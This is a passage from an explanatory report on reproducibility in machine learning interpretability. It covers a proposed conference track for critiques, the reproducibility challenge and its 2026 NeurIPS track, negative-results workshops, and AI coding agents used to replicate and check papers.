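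One case is itself an explanation of neural networks that spread before it was properly tested. Papers in Nature and at NeurIPS reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop units much like the grid cells that mammals use for navigation. This suggested that the task explains why brains have such cells. Schaeffer and others showed that the pattern came from the researchers' less obvious design choices, not from the task.

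The proposed track would accept failed replications, and also critiques of reproducible results that have been misinterpreted, as many saliency maps have been. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim of an influential paper and helps the field improve. The criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues also published a sample submission, which disputes the central claim of a paper that ICLR selected for an oral presentation in 2025.

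Conferences already accept some important refutations, including the BatchNorm study by Santurkar and colleagues that Schaeffer and colleagues cite, so critics could say a separate track is unnecessary. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that such papers have a harder time in review, because reviewers may not care about the work being criticized or may have a stake in it. They acknowledge that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and several of the anecdotes come from their own disputes. A separate track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, and refutations can be wrong. One team announced that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise the claim. Strict reviewing and a reply from the original authors would catch some of these errors. A good reply can improve a lot on the first critique, as the replies to work on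 attention weights and on distributed alignment search did.

Schaeffer and colleagues presented the proposal in the position-paper track of NeurIPS 2025. No major machine learning conference appears to have created a track with that name, but NeurIPS adopted something similar in 2026.

### Places to publish a replication

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge at the ICLR conference in 2018. Participants, many of them students, chose a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported their results. For the round based on NeurIPS 2019, they signed up to reproduce 173 papers. Some university courses built their whole syllabus around the challenge. Its organizers later began sending the best reports to journals. Since 2023 they have sent them to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which gives accepted studies of this kind a reproducibility certification.

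In July 2025, TMLR (2025) listed a certification for the interpretability paper *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, in which Campregher, Chen and colleagues re-examined claims about how attention heads settle a conflict between a fact the model has memorized and a false statement in the prompt. They concluded that these heads suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false statements, since strengthening them could also suppress a correct answer.

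In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS (Sydney, 6 to 13 December), the first time it had a dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, which announced the change, says that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

The NeurIPS reproducibility track is a more cautious step than Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at TMLR, and they do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. The call covers work published since 2025 in leading conferences and journals, so a new test of Guided Backpropagation or of the early attention heatmaps would not qualify. It also provides no way to attach a critique to the original paper. But NeurIPS does welcome tests of whether a claim holds in new settings, and many of the corrections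 to interpretability claims were tests of this kind.

Researchers can present failed experiments less formally at workshops. "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has collected negative results since it first met at NeurIPS in 2020. Ryan Lowe proposed retrospectives, in which authors say what they now think is wrong with their own papers, and his idea led to workshops at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020. However, a workshop paper helps a researcher's career much less than a conference paper does.

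### AI agents that repeat experiments

There have never been enough people willing to replicate studies, but by 2026 software could do much of the work. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) invited anyone to use a coding agent to check a paper accepted by that year's ICML conference and publish a log of its findings on each claim. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered computing credits as prizes, including one for the best falsification. An automated judge checked the logs.

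The turnout was far larger than for any earlier challenge. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers.

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| All claims reproduced | 266, or 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or disputed | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242, or 11% |

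The 23% is not an error rate for the conference, because human reviewers found that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong. Many of the remaining claims stayed undecided because code or data was missing or the agents could run only a small version of the experiment. But the agents did find real mistakes, including a flawed theorem and a program that trained its network on a different formula from the one in the paper. Some authors confirmed the problems and began to correct them. Abid concludes that people still have to supervise the agents, especially to spot bad assumptions. The figures cover all of machine learning, with no separate count for interpretability.

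*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) focuses on interpretability. It presents MechEvalAgent, a system that checks a study's code and data as well as the written paper. The system tests whether the experiments are coherent and whether the results can be reproduced and hold beyond the original setting. Its judgments matched those of human judges more than 80% of the time, and it flagged 51 problems that the human reviewers had missed. Running the code addresses a weakness of ordinary review, in which reviewers see only the written account and the examples the authors chose.

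Agents that find explanations by themselves are harder to assess. The natural test is to give an agent a model that people have already studied and see whether it reaches the published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that an agent's apparent agreement with human experts on this test can hide deeper problems. The test assumes the published explanation is correct, but Shi and colleagues had found that some published circuits contain parts that do little. The agent may also have read the original paper during training, in which case its agreement is not independent evidence. As a first step, *Pitfalls* proposes a measure that does not need a human explanation. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) sets agents the related task of researching sparse autoencoders without help.

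Repeating a paper's experiments is also difficult because papers leave out much of what their authors did. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday, which was trained on 310 tasks to recreate figures removed from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. An agent that learns to fill such gaps could make replication routine, but it would still be repeating the original experiment. Rerunning the code for a saliency map will produce the same convincing picture every time. Researchers had to devise new experiments, with randomized baselines, to expose the failures of 2018 and later.
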